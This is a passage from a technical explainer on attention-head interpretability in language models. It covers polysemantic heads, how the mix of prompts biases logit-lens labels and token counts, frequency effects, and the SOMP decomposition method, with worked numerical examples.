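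One of these heads was known to help the model track line width by attending from one newline to the previous one. On broad text, it also attends from the second piece of a split number to the first, as in "1776", which the tokeniser splits into "1" and "776", and it does the same in long words such as "interpretability". The researchers collected the queries, keys and outputs for the token pairs with the largest outputs and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which vectors vary most. The newline, number and word behaviours formed separate clusters in all three sets. The researchers are fairly confident that these are unrelated jobs, but they treat the clusters as a source of hypotheses because a visible difference between vectors need not affect what the head does.

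A second head gave the opposite result. Earlier work had described it as selecting the answer to multiple-choice questions, but in a broad sample of text, none of the examples that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. Its queries, keys and outputs formed one continuous cloud. In quizzes, sentiment classification and dialogue, it seemed to find and copy content that the model had marked as relevant. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head has one broad job, but they are not fully convinced because they have no description precise enough to check against every example.

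Even a precise rule can describe only part of a head's job. For a third head, the researchers wrote 185 sentences that list five cities as belonging to one country, though one of the five is foreign. In 98% of them, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any other city. The rule was much less clear on natural text, where some examples had nothing to do with places and others only mentioned places from the same region.

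Generic text can also mislead in the other direction. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) predicts what heads do on generic text from their average behaviour. In Gemma, the heads that carried task information in causal tests were among the most predictable, so they would have looked ordinary in a sample of generic text alone. The paper also reads the difference between a head's output and its average. For one head, this difference gives "minimum", "whopping" and "maximum" in a passage about tickets at $1,000 a head, and "whatsoever" after "little, if any". Subtracting the average can reveal a job that is rare in the sample.

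### How many heads have several jobs

For their estimate that about 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small have several jobs, Kissane and colleagues trained one sparse autoencoder per layer on the mixed value vectors of all its heads, placed side by side. Each feature the autoencoder learns is a direction in this long vector, so the direction divides into one slice per head. If $f_{i,k}$ is head $k$'s slice of feature $i$, the head's share of the feature is

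$$h_{i,k}=\frac{\lVert f_{i,k}\rVert}{\sum_j \lVert f_{i,j}\rVert}.$$

For example, if the slices of three heads have lengths 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the first head's share is 80%. For each head, the researchers took the ten features with the largest shares and read the texts that activate them. In 14 of the 144 heads, all ten features were closely related. The other 130 had at least some unrelated features, so the researchers inferred that these heads do at least two different tasks.

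The figure could be too high or too low. One stray feature out of ten is enough to count a head as having several jobs. Kissane and colleagues warn that they may have missed single-job heads because the common pattern was too abstract to see in a few features, or because the autoencoder had learned misleading features. They also say that their method can't prove that a head has only one job. All ten features may belong to its most conspicuous one. The share favours features that depend on one head, so it tends to miss work that heads do together, and it doesn't account for how often a feature is active.

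The researchers checked one head, head 2 in layer 10, without using the autoencoder. Its features suggested that it both copies a digit from earlier in the text (as in "Image 2/8... Image 5/8") and completes the random characters at the end of a web link. The researchers built a set of prompts for each task and ablated every head in the layer, one at a time. Ablating head 2 increased the loss most on both sets. This confirms that the head matters for both tasks, though it may have a broader job, such as writing short strings of characters. The researchers tested only one of the 130 heads this way.

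These are early results on small models. GPT-2 small has about 100 million parameters, and researchers found most of the heads described above in two Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion. Evidence from larger models also suggests that heads do more than one job, but it measures something different. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) classifies where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attend, leaving out the attention that heads place on a "sink" position when they have nothing to write. For the median head, the most common type of attention accounted for less than a quarter of the total. The paper calls the heads "mixtures rather than instances of one operation". A head could attend in several ways to do one job, so these figures can't be compared with the 90%. In translation models, *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware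 Machine Translation* (2026) likewise finds heads that serve several relations between words.

*Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) objects to any catalogue of named heads, arguing that fixed names are too crude for heads with several meanings and hide how heads are related. This is a fair objection to a bare label such as "successor head", but a label is still useful if it states which prompts it holds for.

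### Jobs that several heads share

Two heads can also seem to do the same job when their jobs differ slightly. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in layer 5. An induction head continues repeated text. If "A B" occurred earlier and "A" appears again, the head attends to "B" and raises the logit of "B". Kissane and colleagues found that head 5 attends to the right token after a single matching token, while head 1 does so reliably only after at least two. When they corrupted real examples so that only one token still matched, head 1's average attention to the right token fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5's remained at 0.43. The two heads would look redundant on prompts with long repetitions.

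True duplicate heads are hard to detect by ablating one at a time. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that if two components do the same thing, removing only one has little effect, but removing both can have a large one. An analyst who suspects duplicates therefore has to ablate them together.

A harder possibility is that heads share several jobs so that no single head's output can be understood alone. Researchers call this attention-head superposition, and it would let a model do more jobs than it has heads. Chughtai and colleagues give a hypothetical example with two heads, X and Y, and three possible answers, A, B and C. Head X is active when the prompt calls for A or B, and head Y when it calls for A or C.

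| Prompt calls for | Active heads | Added to A | Added to B | Added to C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | X alone | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| A | Y alone | 1 | −2 | 2 |
| A | X and Y summed | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| B | X | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| C | Y | 1 | −2 | 2 |

On a prompt whose correct answer is A, head X's top token is B and head Y's is C, but the sum of their outputs favours A. An analyst reading the heads separately would label X "B" and Y "C" and miss that together they produce A. Removing either head would also change the answer, whereas removing one of two duplicate heads would not.

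Attention heads can also share work because tokens compete for each head's attention. Suppose a head always prefers token P to token Q. If it attends to Q, then P must be absent, so the head can leave out every answer that requires P. A second head with the opposite preference can rule out other answers, so that only the right one gets support from both. Luger and colleagues do not know how often real heads rank tokens this way, and looking at one pair of tokens at a time would not reveal the ranking.

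The evidence for superposition between heads is weak so far. Chughtai and colleagues began their project partly to look for it in factual recall, but concluded that the model relied too little on the mechanism their example requires. They also report that Jermyn and colleagues, who proposed the idea in 2023, later decided that their toy model was not quite an example of it. In 2026, Luger and colleagues still had no confirmed case in a real language model and were unsure whether the toy models capture anything that real heads do.

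Finding unrelated jobs in one head is not evidence of superposition, because a head can write the output of each job in a different direction, which lets later components distinguish the jobs from that head's output alone. A neuron writes a single fixed vector, so if it has two meanings, later components need other neurons to distinguish them.

### A procedure

The analyst first groups prompts by the kind of answer that completes them, using the same subjects in every group where possible. "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" and "Michael Jordan is from the country of" differ only in what is being asked about him, so a difference between the head's readings can't come from the subject. In the following invented example, all prompts are about athletes, and the numbers are average centred scores.

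| Prompt asks for | Head P, sports | Head P, countries | Head Q, sports | Head Q, countries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A sport | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| A country | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.0 |

Head Q writes sports whatever the question is, so it has one job and does it even on two groups of prompts that don't ask for a sport. Head P's output changes with the question. It may have two unrelated jobs, or the single job of writing members of whatever category the prompt names. Prompts that ask for a language or a colour can help decide between these explanations. If P raises the logits of languages and colours too, the single job becomes more likely, and if it contributes nothing on those prompts, two unrelated jobs become more likely. Varying the subject while keeping the question fixed then shows whether the head's output depends on the subject.

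Next, the analyst inspects the head on general text. Positions where its output is largest, or where removing its contribution hurts the prediction most, show its strongest effects. A random sample shows how common each behaviour is. If a job occurs at one position in a thousand, a sample of 3,000 positions has about a 5% chance of missing it. The chance is higher if the positions come from only a few documents, because rare jobs tend to cluster.

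It helps to write a rule for each suspected job that a program can apply, as Gould and colleagues did, and to report the share of cases that no rule covers. The rules should come from one part of the sample and the counts from another. Ablating the head on a separate set of prompts for each job, alongside the other heads in its layer, shows whether the jobs matter to the model's predictions. Luger and colleagues would like to see a stricter test, in which someone replaces the head with several heads that each do one of the jobs and checks that together they reproduce the original output.

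## Why frequent attributes dominate the reading of a polysemantic head

A head with two unrelated functions can get a label that mentions only one of them. Analysts usually base the label on a score or token list that covers many prompts, and both depend on how many of those prompts involve each function. If the correct answer to most of the prompts is a country, the head looks like a country head, even if it writes months just as strongly when the answer is a month.

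### Share times strength

The effect follows from how averages work. Let $p_B$ be the share of prompts that call for attribute $B$, and let $m_{A\mid B}$ be the component's mean score for attribute $A$ on those prompts. The shares together make up the prompt mix, with prompts that call for none of the listed attributes as a group of their own. An average over all prompts is the weighted average of the group means, so the attribute score splits into

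$$S(c,A)=\sum_B p_B\,m_{A\mid B}.$$

This holds for every component and every set of prompts. For a head that writes an attribute only when a prompt calls for it, all terms but one are zero:

$$S(c,A)=p_A\,s_A,\qquad s_A=m_{A\mid A}.$$

The strength $s_A$ describes the head. The share $p_A$ describes only the analyst's choice of prompts.

Take 100 prompts, of which 80 call for a country and 20 for a month. A head adds 3 to the centred logits of country names on every country prompt and 3 to those of months on every month prompt. Its average scores are

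$$\frac{80\cdot 3}{100}=2.4\ \text{for countries},\qquad \frac{20\cdot 3}{100}=0.6\ \text{for months}.$$

The head seems to write countries four times as strongly as months, but only because the prompts contain them in a ratio of 80 to 20. If the proportions were reversed, the two scores would swap. For months to score as high as countries on the original prompts, the head would have to write months with a strength of 12.

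Real heads also write a little of an attribute on prompts that don't involve it, and the mix of prompts magnifies these contributions too. Suppose the head lowers months by 0.75 on country prompts. Its average for months is then 0.2 · 3 − 0.8 · 0.75 = 0, and the head seems unrelated to months. If it raises months by 0.75 on country prompts instead, the average is 1.2, twice what it would be if the head left months unchanged on those prompts. In both cases, the head's output on the 80 country prompts affects its month score as much as its output on the 20 month prompts.

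Averaging over the month prompts alone recovers the correct strength of 3. But this estimate uses only 20 prompts, so its standard error is twice that of the country estimate if individual scores vary equally in both groups.

### Labels and rankings

The prompt mix affects labels more than it affects rankings. The table compares the mixed head with two invented heads that write only months. The first adds 1 on month prompts and nothing on other prompts, while the second adds 0.7 on every prompt.

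| Head | Month score, 80 country and 20 month prompts | Month score, 50 of each | Highest-scoring attribute at 80 to 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed, strength 3 for both attributes | 0.6 | 1.5 | Countries |
| Months only, strength 1 when called for | 0.2 | 0.5 | Months |
| Months only, 0.7 on every prompt | 0.7 | 0.7 | Months |

The months-only head of strength 1 ranks below the mixed head because the mixed head writes months more strongly. This ranking would hold under any mix of prompts, since both scores contain the same share of month prompts.

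The head that writes months on every prompt does change rank, from first when 20% of the prompts call for months to second when 50% do. It swaps ranks with the mixed head at a share of about 23% (0.7 divided by 3).

Labelling each head by its highest-scoring attribute is more misleading. An analyst who labels the heads on the 80 to 20 mix and then searches for those labelled "months" will find the two weaker heads but miss the head that writes months most strongly on prompts that require a month.

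Real datasets can be far more lopsided than 80 to 20. In the trivia questions that Basile and colleagues used, only about 6% of the answers are countries. At that share, a head that adds 3 to country names on country questions and nothing on others averages 0.18, so it would rank below a head that adds 0.2 to country names on every question. This may be one reason why, in intervention tests, the heads they selected by mean logit mattered just as much for other questions.

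### Counting top tokens

The mix has a different effect when we count top tokens. Each token gets one vote for every prompt that has it in its top five. Suppose the mixed head always raises the same five countries on country prompts and the same five months on month prompts. With 51 country prompts and 49 month prompts, each country gets 51 votes and each month gets 49, so a list of the five tokens with the most votes contains only countries.

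The average scores on these prompts are 1.53 for countries and 1.47 for months, which most people would read as a tie. But when we count tokens instead, all five are countries, and replacing two country prompts with month prompts would change all five to months.

The more common attribute does not always win, though. If the head spreads its votes evenly over $k_A$ different tokens on the $n_A$ prompts that call for attribute $A$, each token gets

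$$v_A=\frac{5\,n_A}{k_A}$$

votes. Suppose that on the 80 country prompts the head raises different countries each time, so that its 400 votes are spread over 40 names. Each name gets 10 votes. The 20 month prompts produce only 100 votes, but if these all go to the same five months, each month gets 20. The list now consists entirely of months, even though four fifths of the prompts call for countries and the average score still favours countries by 2.4 to 0.6.

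Counting therefore favours frequent tokens, which need not belong to the most frequent attribute. This gives small, closed categories such as months and digits an advantage over large ones such as countries or surnames. In the example, countries would tie with months if the head spread its votes over 20 names instead of 40. Votes in real data are also uneven. If "France" reached the top five on 30 of the 80 country prompts, it would lead the list, followed by months, and the analyst would probably suspect noise.

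Spelling variants have the opposite effect to spreading. A head that raises one variant of a word often also raises its plural, its capitalised form and the form with a leading space, so one word can take up most of the five places.

### The counted lists for Mistral-7B

Basile and colleagues give counted lists for two more heads besides the months and numbers heads of Mistral-7B. They also chose the labels, which fit the cleaner lists that their method, SOMP, finds for the same heads.

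| Head | Label | Five most frequent top tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 18, head 27 | Politics | vaccine, Covid, pandemic, COVID, Soviet |
| Layer 24, head 20 | Nationality | American, Americans, California, America, American |
| Layer 25, head 14 | Months | Sunday, breakfast, Oct, October, February |
| Layer 30, head 28 | Numbers | 8, u, u, n, 9 |

The list for the nationality head shows how one member of a category can crowd out the rest. All five tokens concern the United States, and four are forms of one word (the two entries for "American" presumably differ in a leading space). An analyst who saw only this list would probably label the head "America". The list may look this way because the questions often concern the United States, or because the head writes "American" more strongly than "German" when each is called for. The paper gives neither vote counts nor scores by type of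 question, so either explanation is possible.

The politics head is harder to explain by the prompt mix. The questions come from TriviaQA, which was published in 2017, and Covid was not named until 2020, so no question can have it as the answer. The share of prompts that call for it is zero, and share times strength therefore predicts an average of zero. The head must be raising Covid tokens on prompts that call for something else. The short formula leaves out this effect, so describing the head requires the full sum over groups of prompts.

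The word "breakfast" could be in the list for the months head because the head has a second, unrelated job. The head may instead have one broad job, writing words for times, which would also explain "Sunday". Or "breakfast" may be filler that reaches the top five on many prompts because the head isn't writing much else on those prompts.

Another candidate is the text that all the prompts share. Each prompt begins with the same instruction to answer in one to three words, so this instruction in effect has a share of 100%. If a head raises a token in response to the instruction, that token can be counted for every question. This would matter most if the counted lists, like the SOMP lists, average over all prompt tokens. An analyst could check by rewording the instruction and seeing which tokens drop out of the lists.

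The four lists are repetitive and can mislead, but the researchers did not change the mix of questions and look again, so the lists are not evidence that a common attribute hid a rarer one.

### Three meanings of "frequent"

An attribute can be frequent in the analysed prompts, frequent in the model's training text, or made up of tokens that are common in general. These often occur together, since a random sample of web text contains roughly what the model saw in training, but they affect the reading differently.

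| Where the attribute or token is frequent | What this changes | Effect of using equal numbers of prompts per attribute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In the analysed prompts | The share $p_A$ | Removes the advantage |
| In the training text | Possibly the strength $s_A$ | Leaves the advantage in place |
| In the vocabulary, through a direction that common tokens share | The scores of common tokens on any prompt | Leaves the advantage in place, even on prompts that call for neither attribute |

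The shared direction needs some explanation. Suppose the unembedding row of token $t$ has the form $u_t=f_t\,g+v_t$, where $f_t$ is the logarithm of the token's frequency minus its average over the vocabulary, $g$ is a fixed direction, and $v_t$ is everything else. Leaving aside the scale of the final normalisation, a head that writes $o$ contributes

$$\langle o,u_t\rangle=f_t\,\langle o,g\rangle+\langle o,v_t\rangle .$$

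If $\langle o,g\rangle$ is 0.25, a comma with $f_t=8$ gets 2 from the first term and "October" with $f_t=2$ gets 0.5. The comma's advantage of 1.5 is unrelated to what the prompt requires, and centring doesn't remove it. This advantage is still part of the head's direct contribution, and raising or lowering common tokens is the main function of some neurons. But it misleads an analyst who takes it as evidence about an attribute.

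A related bias comes from the constant $b_t$ that the final normalisation adds to each token's logit. In GPT-2 small, this constant correlates at about 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency. In readings of the whole residual stream at the earliest layer, removing it worsens the median rank of the token that the model eventually predicts from 43 to 910. The Jacobian lens, a 2026 variant that multiplies the stream by a fitted matrix before the usual output step, adds the same constant, and removing it worsens the median rank from 2,759 to 40,992.

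Good ranks can therefore be misleading. A version of the Jacobian lens that kept only 1% of the matrix beat the logit lens by this measure at 7 of 11 layers, but across 60 test prompts its top token was always one of nine fillers, such as commas and spaces.

For single components, the remedy is to leave $b_t$ out. Passing a head's output through the model's complete normalisation function adds $b_t$ to that head's scores, so an analyst who does this for every head will find that they all seem to favour common tokens.

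The logit lens also has biases that need not follow token frequency. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) compares readings of intermediate layers with the final output of GPT-Neo-2.7B and finds that the lens systematically gives some tokens too much probability until the very end of the network. The paper proposes the tuned lens, which applies a small linear correction for each layer, trained to match the final output. This removes much of the bias from a reading of the whole stream, but the reading then depends partly on the training.

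*Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) takes a more direct approach and optionally subtracts a multiple of each token's log frequency from its logit:

$$\tilde z(t)=z(t)-\alpha\log p_{\text{bg}}(t).$$

Here $p_{\text{bg}}(t)$ is the token's background frequency and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The paper applies this correction to whole hidden states, but applying it to a single head would be risky. With $\alpha=1$, a token that makes up one in a million tokens of text gains 9.2 relative to a token that makes up one in a hundred. Single heads often contribute about 1 to a logit, so the corrected list would mostly show which tokens are rare. Comparing the head's scores on prompts that call for the attribute with its scores on prompts that don't is safer, because any advantage a token has equally on both sets cancels.

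None of these corrections changes the prompt mix, so the mixed head would still average 2.4 for countries and 0.6 for months even if they completely removed the effect of token frequency from the scores.

### When the model itself favours frequent attributes

A reading full of frequent attributes can also be an accurate measure of what a head adds on average in ordinary text. For that purpose, it is right to weight the strength of each attribute by its share of the prompts, provided the prompts are a fair sample of that text. A job that comes up in one prompt in a thousand has little effect on the average, even if the head does it strongly, so the average shouldn't be treated as a list of what the head can write.

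The strength itself may also be higher for attributes or facts that were frequent in training. The best-known evidence, on capital cities, comes from *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023). Its prompts first state a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then ask for the capital of Poland. The model can answer with the capital it memorised in training (Warsaw) or the one in the prompt (London). The researchers combined 248 countries with one another's capitals into 62,992 prompts and counted how often each name occurs in the Pile, the training text of the Pythia models.

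The more often a country occurs in the training text, the more often the models answered with its memorised capital. Larger models, up to 2.8 billion parameters, gave more memorised answers overall, and the increase appeared first for the most frequent countries. Every country appears in the same number of prompts, so frequency in the prompts can't explain this.

The researchers then looked for heads responsible for the memorised answers. They measured the difference between each head's contributions to the two cities on 200 prompts, drawn equally from ten frequency bands. Other studies could usefully copy this sampling, which keeps well-known countries from dominating the choice of heads. The heads' roles still varied from one batch of five prompts to the next, but some heads consistently pushed towards one of the two answers.

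In Pythia-1.4B, head 7 of layer 15 had the strongest effect on memorised answers. Multiplying its value vectors by −0.7 cut the share of memorised answers from 43% to 4% and raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 26% to 86%. It also made the share of each answer roughly the same for countries that were rare in the training data and those that were frequent.

The flattening is fairly weak evidence that this head writes the capitals of frequent countries more strongly. With only 4% of memorised answers left, rare and frequent countries could hardly differ, whatever the head was doing before. Strengthening a different head, which promotes the city in the prompt, did not remove the influence of frequency, but that change was also much milder, raising the share of answers from the prompt by only 12 percentage points. A direct test would plot the head's contribution to the correct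 capital for each frequency band before any intervention, but Yu and colleagues don't report one. Their results establish that the model's behaviour depends on training frequency, and suggest that this head is involved.

The dependence also matters when analysts keep only the prompts that the model completes correctly. If models recall rare facts less reliably, this filter removes more prompts about obscure countries than about famous ones. Training frequency then also affects the prompt mix, skewing an initially balanced set toward famous countries.

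A toy model suggests why training might lead a head to write the most important attributes more strongly. In *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022) studied a network that has to add up the squares of several inputs, each weighted by its importance, using fewer internal dimensions than inputs. When large input values are rare, the best solution gives each of the most important inputs its own dimension, makes less important inputs share dimensions, and ignores the least important.

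Their formulas give exact values for a small case with two dimensions and five inputs. One input has importance 1 and the other four have importance 0.5, and all have a kurtosis of 7. (Kurtosis measures how much of the variation comes from rare, large values; a normal distribution has 3.) The important input gets its own dimension and the correct weight of 1. The other four share the second dimension, and each gets a weight of 0.25, half the correct value, so an input with half the importance gets only a quarter of the weight.

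The toy model is about neurons rather than attention heads, and all its inputs are equally frequent, so importance in it is not the same as frequency. In a language model, however, a frequent attribute usually affects the training loss more, and a head has a limited number of dimensions to write with. The same pressure could therefore make a head write frequent attributes more strongly. This is uncertain, because a head may have enough dimensions for its few tasks without any sharing.

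Common tokens can also dominate because the model has little other information to use. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, read the residual stream of four models with the tuned lens. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens of English Wikipedia made up more than 75% of the top predictions, compared with 33% at the output. About 80% of those early predictions changed by the last layer. The researchers argue that predicting common words is the best strategy for a model with almost no context.

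The tuned lens makes this harder to judge. It is trained to match the final output, so where the stream holds little usable information, the lens itself does best by predicting common tokens. The researchers report checks on the lens that support their view. Even so, their result is about the whole stream and can't show what any single head writes. Given that result, though, it would be unwise to dismiss every common token in an early layer as an artefact.

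For a head with two attributes, such as countries and months, the analyst can run equal numbers of comparable prompts for each. If the head still writes countries more strongly than months, the prompt mix is not the reason. The analyst can then check prompts that call for neither attribute. If the gap is the same size on those prompts, this suggests that the head has a general preference for certain tokens. A gap that appears only when the prompts call for the attributes suggests that the head writes one attribute more strongly than the other.

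### Evidence from changing the data

No published experiment seems to have kept a head fixed, varied the shares of two kinds of prompts, and recorded when the head's label changes. So the claim that common attributes hide rarer ones rests on the arithmetic above and on indirect evidence.

The closest measurement comes from models that process both images and text. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compares the 100 highest-ranked heads under different selection methods. Two random halves of the same data share 96 to 99 of these heads, so chance has little effect. Switching between a set of comics and a set of photographs keeps a median of 84, while changing the type of question keeps only 55, with a range from 35 to 79. The type of question can thus matter more than the choice of images. However, the paper replaces one type of question entirely with another, and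 it ranks heads instead of labelling what they write.

Basile and colleagues found a similar pattern in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, another model for images and text. They selected 16 heads for each of six image collections. The two collections of digits shared many heads, as did the two of satellite and aerial images. But each collection has its own class names, so the word list changed along with the images, and the comparison can't separate the effect of the prompts from that of the list.

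For image encoders, *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* compares the main directions along which each head's output varies on ImageNet, a large general photo collection, with those on 13 other image sets. In the early layers of OpenCLIP-L, the directions are almost the same for every set. They differ more in later layers, where heads specialise. One head that specialises in shades of grey gives very different results on ImageNet and on a set of greyscale drawings of the same classes. A summary of what a late head writes therefore depends on the data, at least in this kind of model. However, these heads don't write next-token logits, and the image sets differ in much more than how often a few attributes appear.

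The best indirect evidence from language models is the line-width head that Luger and colleagues examined. Its other functions became visible only on broad text. This evidence is mainly about attention, so we can't tell from it on what share of prompts those functions would have appeared in a logit lens reading.

The missing experiment would be cheap. Head 31 of layer 13 in Pythia-2.8b, which writes both sports and countries, would be a good subject. The analyst would compute its scores once on a few hundred prompts of each kind, then draw samples in which the share of sport prompts rises from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. If the head writes each attribute only when called for, the sports average should overtake the countries average at

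$$p_{\text{sport}}=\frac{s_{\text{country}}}{s_{\text{sport}}+s_{\text{country}}}.$$

With strengths of 3 for sports and 1 for countries, the label would change once sport prompts made up more than a quarter of the sample. The counted list could change at a quite different share, depending on how many names the votes are spread across.

The experiment would measure how far contributions on unrelated prompts move the point where the label changes away from the predicted share. It would not test the formula for the average, which is true of any set of numbers. Repeating the experiment over many heads would also show how many labels depend on the particular mix of prompts in one analyst's dataset.

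## Separating the attributes that one head writes

Several methods can separate what a head writes from how often the prompts elicit it. They range from only rearranging scores the analyst already has, which takes the least compute, to training a second network, which takes the most.

### Separate averages for each kind of prompt

In the example with 80 country prompts and 20 month prompts, averaging each attribute's score only over the prompts that call for it gives the head's actual strength, 3 for both attributes. Subtracting the attribute's average score on the other prompts also helps. The difference is still 3 for the mixed head, but it is zero for the head that adds 0.7 to months on every prompt, because that head doesn't respond to the question.

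If the analyst needs one average over the whole dataset, weights can balance the mix. With $K$ groups and $N$ prompts, each prompt in a group of size $n_B$ gets the weight

$$w_B=\frac{N}{K\,n_B}.$$

In the example, each country prompt gets a weight of 0.625 and each month prompt a weight of 2.5, and both attributes score 1.5. Dropping 60 country prompts would give the same scores but waste data. Weighting becomes risky when a group is very small. With 97 country prompts and 3 month prompts, each month prompt has a weight of about 17, so one odd prompt can determine the month score.

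Sorting and weighting only help with attributes the analyst has thought of. For example, no grouping by answer would reveal the Covid tokens of the politics head in Mistral-7B. Balancing countries against months also doesn't balance the countries among themselves, so if half the country questions are about the United States, "American" can still crowd out "German".

### Dividing by the size of the output

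Suppose the head adds 3 to the logits of the right category on both country and month prompts, but its output has length 10 on country prompts and length 4 on month prompts. Dividing by the length gives 0.3 for countries and 0.75 for months, even though the effect on the logits is the same. The scores differ because the head's output on month prompts is more purely about months, while on country prompts the head also writes a lot of other things.

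The division stops heads or prompts with large outputs from dominating a comparison, but it doesn't change the mix of prompts. The average over all 100 prompts is still higher for countries (0.24) than for months (0.15).

Dividing by the output's length can also magnify noise. On a prompt unrelated to the head's functions, its output might have length 0.1 and contribute 0.06 to country names. The ratio is then 0.6, twice the value on real country prompts. A safer score divides the total contribution over a group of prompts by the total length.

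### SOMP, step by step

Grouped scores require a list of attributes in advance. Simultaneous Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (SOMP) can propose these attributes. Basile and colleagues applied this older signal-processing algorithm to attention heads. It approximates a head's outputs on many prompts using the same small set of token directions for all of them.

Let $h_n$ be the head's output on prompt $n$, let $u_t$ be the unembedding row of token $t$, and let $r_n$ be the part of $h_n$ that is still unexplained. At the start, $r_n=h_n$ and the set $T$ of chosen tokens is empty. Each round has three steps.

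1. For every token, compute the dot product of its row with each $r_n$, take absolute values, and add them up over the prompts. The token with the largest sum joins $T$:

$$t^{*}=\arg\max_t\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big|\langle r_n,u_t\rangle\big| .$$

2. Fit every output again, using all the tokens in $T$ at once. Least squares finds the coefficients $w_{n,t}$ that minimise

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big\lVert h_n-\sum_{t\in T}w_{n,t}\,u_t\Big\rVert^2 .$$

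3. Subtract the fitted part from each $h_n$ to get the new $r_n$, and start the next round.

The algorithm stops after a fixed number of rounds. The formulas in the paper's main text add the new token to $T$ before the refit. The pseudocode in the appendix refits with the old set, which would select the first token twice, so an implementation should follow the main text.

With a single prompt and a single round, the sum in step 1 has one term, $|\langle h,u_t\rangle|$. This is the absolute value of the logit that the logit lens assigns to token $t$, apart from the final normalisation. Basile and colleagues therefore describe the logit lens as one step of matching pursuit on one example. Unlike the logit lens, however, SOMP ignores the sign when it ranks tokens, so a head that strongly suppresses "Google" can have "Google" at the top of its SOMP list. The coefficients $w_{n,t}$ distinguish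 suppression from promotion, since they are negative on prompts where the head lowers the token's logit.

The refit prevents repetition. Suppose the rows for "American" with and without a leading space both have length 1 and a dot product of 0.9, and the head writes exactly three times the row with the space. The logit lens scores the two tokens 3 and 2.7, so both reach the top of the list. After SOMP chooses the row with the space and refits, none of the head's output remains unexplained, so the other row scores zero.

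The lists for the four Mistral-7B heads show this effect. When Basile and colleagues counted top tokens instead, the nationality head's list contained only words about the United States.

| Head | Label | First five tokens chosen by SOMP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 18, head 27 | Politics | COVID, Soviet, Obama, Biden, Clinton |
| Layer 24, head 20 | Nationality | British, American, European, German, English |
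| Layer 25, head 14 | Months | December, July, April, October, February |
| Layer 30, head 28 | Numbers | 9, 1, 3, 7, five |

These lists are much easier to label than the counted ones. "Sunday" and "breakfast" are gone from the months list, and the stray letters are gone from the numbers list. But the researchers picked the four heads as examples of specialised heads and don't report how much of each head's output five directions explain. If the first five month directions explained only 30% of the output, a second job could easily be hidden in the rest. An analyst should record the share explained after every round and keep reading the list as long as that share rises noticeably.

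### The 80 to 20 example

To apply SOMP to the mixed head, we assume for now that one direction of length 1 represents all countries and a second, orthogonal to it and also of length 1, represents all months. The head writes three times the country direction on 80 prompts and three times the month direction on 20.

| Round | Sum for countries | Sum for months | Chosen | Share of squared output explained so far |
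| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80 · 3 = 240 | 20 · 3 = 60 | Countries | 80% |
| 2 | 0 | 60 | Months | 100% |

SOMP picks countries first because they are more frequent. Once it has subtracted them, only the months are left to pick, so the list includes both attributes. The coefficients also show that the head writes countries and months on different prompts, because the country coefficient is 3 exactly where the month coefficient is 0. If the head wrote both on every prompt, both coefficients would be 3 on every prompt.

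In real models a category has many tokens, and the order then depends on how similar their directions are. Suppose the country prompts are spread evenly over 40 countries and the month prompts over 5 months. If all these directions are at right angles, each country gets a sum of 6 and each month 12, so months come first. If the directions of any two countries, or any two months, have a dot product of 0.3, each prompt also adds to the sums of the other tokens in its category. The sums rise to about 76 for each country and 26 for each month, so countries come first again. Unlike a count of top tokens, SOMP can combine support from related words, provided their rows point in similar directions.

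### Ranking heads by explained variance

SOMP can also rank heads for a known attribute. The analyst keeps only the unembedding rows of the attribute's tokens, runs SOMP with this smaller dictionary (Basile and colleagues typically used 50 rounds), and computes the explained share

$$E(A)=1-\frac{\sum_n\lVert r_n\rVert^2}{\sum_n\lVert h_n\rVert^2}.$$

Heads with the largest shares count as the most specialised. Intervening on the heads that Basile and colleagues selected this way affected country answers more than other answers.

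The prompt mix still influences this ranking. In the example, the country dictionary explains 80% of the mixed head's squared output and the month dictionary 20%, although the head writes both with the same strength. For attributes at right angles, the share is

$$E(A)=\frac{p_A\,s_A^2}{\sum_B p_B\,s_B^2}.$$

An attribute's share depends on the square of the strength with which the head writes it. If the head wrote months with a strength of 6 instead of 3, the two shares would be equal, even though the average score for months would be only half the score for countries. With the strength for months left at 3, running SOMP on equal numbers of country and month prompts gives each attribute a 50% share.

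Even on balanced prompts, the ranking is biased against heads that write several attributes, because a head's shares for separate attributes can't add up to more than 100%. The months-only head, which writes months with a strength of 1, has a month share of 100% and outranks the mixed head, which writes months three times as strongly. To find the heads that write months most strongly, one can multiply each head's month share by its total squared output. On the 80 to 20 prompts, this gives 180 for the mixed head and 20 for the months-only head.

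The variance attributed to each attribute depends on whether the analyst first subtracts the head's average output. The formulas in the paper use the outputs without this subtraction, so attribute $A$ contributes $p_As_A^2$. With the subtraction, it contributes $p_A(1-p_A)s_A^2$. For the mix of 80 to 20, this is 1.44 for both attributes, so their shares become equal without any balancing.

That equality is guaranteed only when the dataset has exactly two groups. If half the prompts call for countries, a tenth for months and the rest for neither, the contributions are 2.25 and 0.81, so the contribution from countries is almost three times as large (it would be five times as large without the subtraction). The subtraction also removes anything the head writes on every prompt, so the head that always adds 0.7 to months would have no output left to explain.

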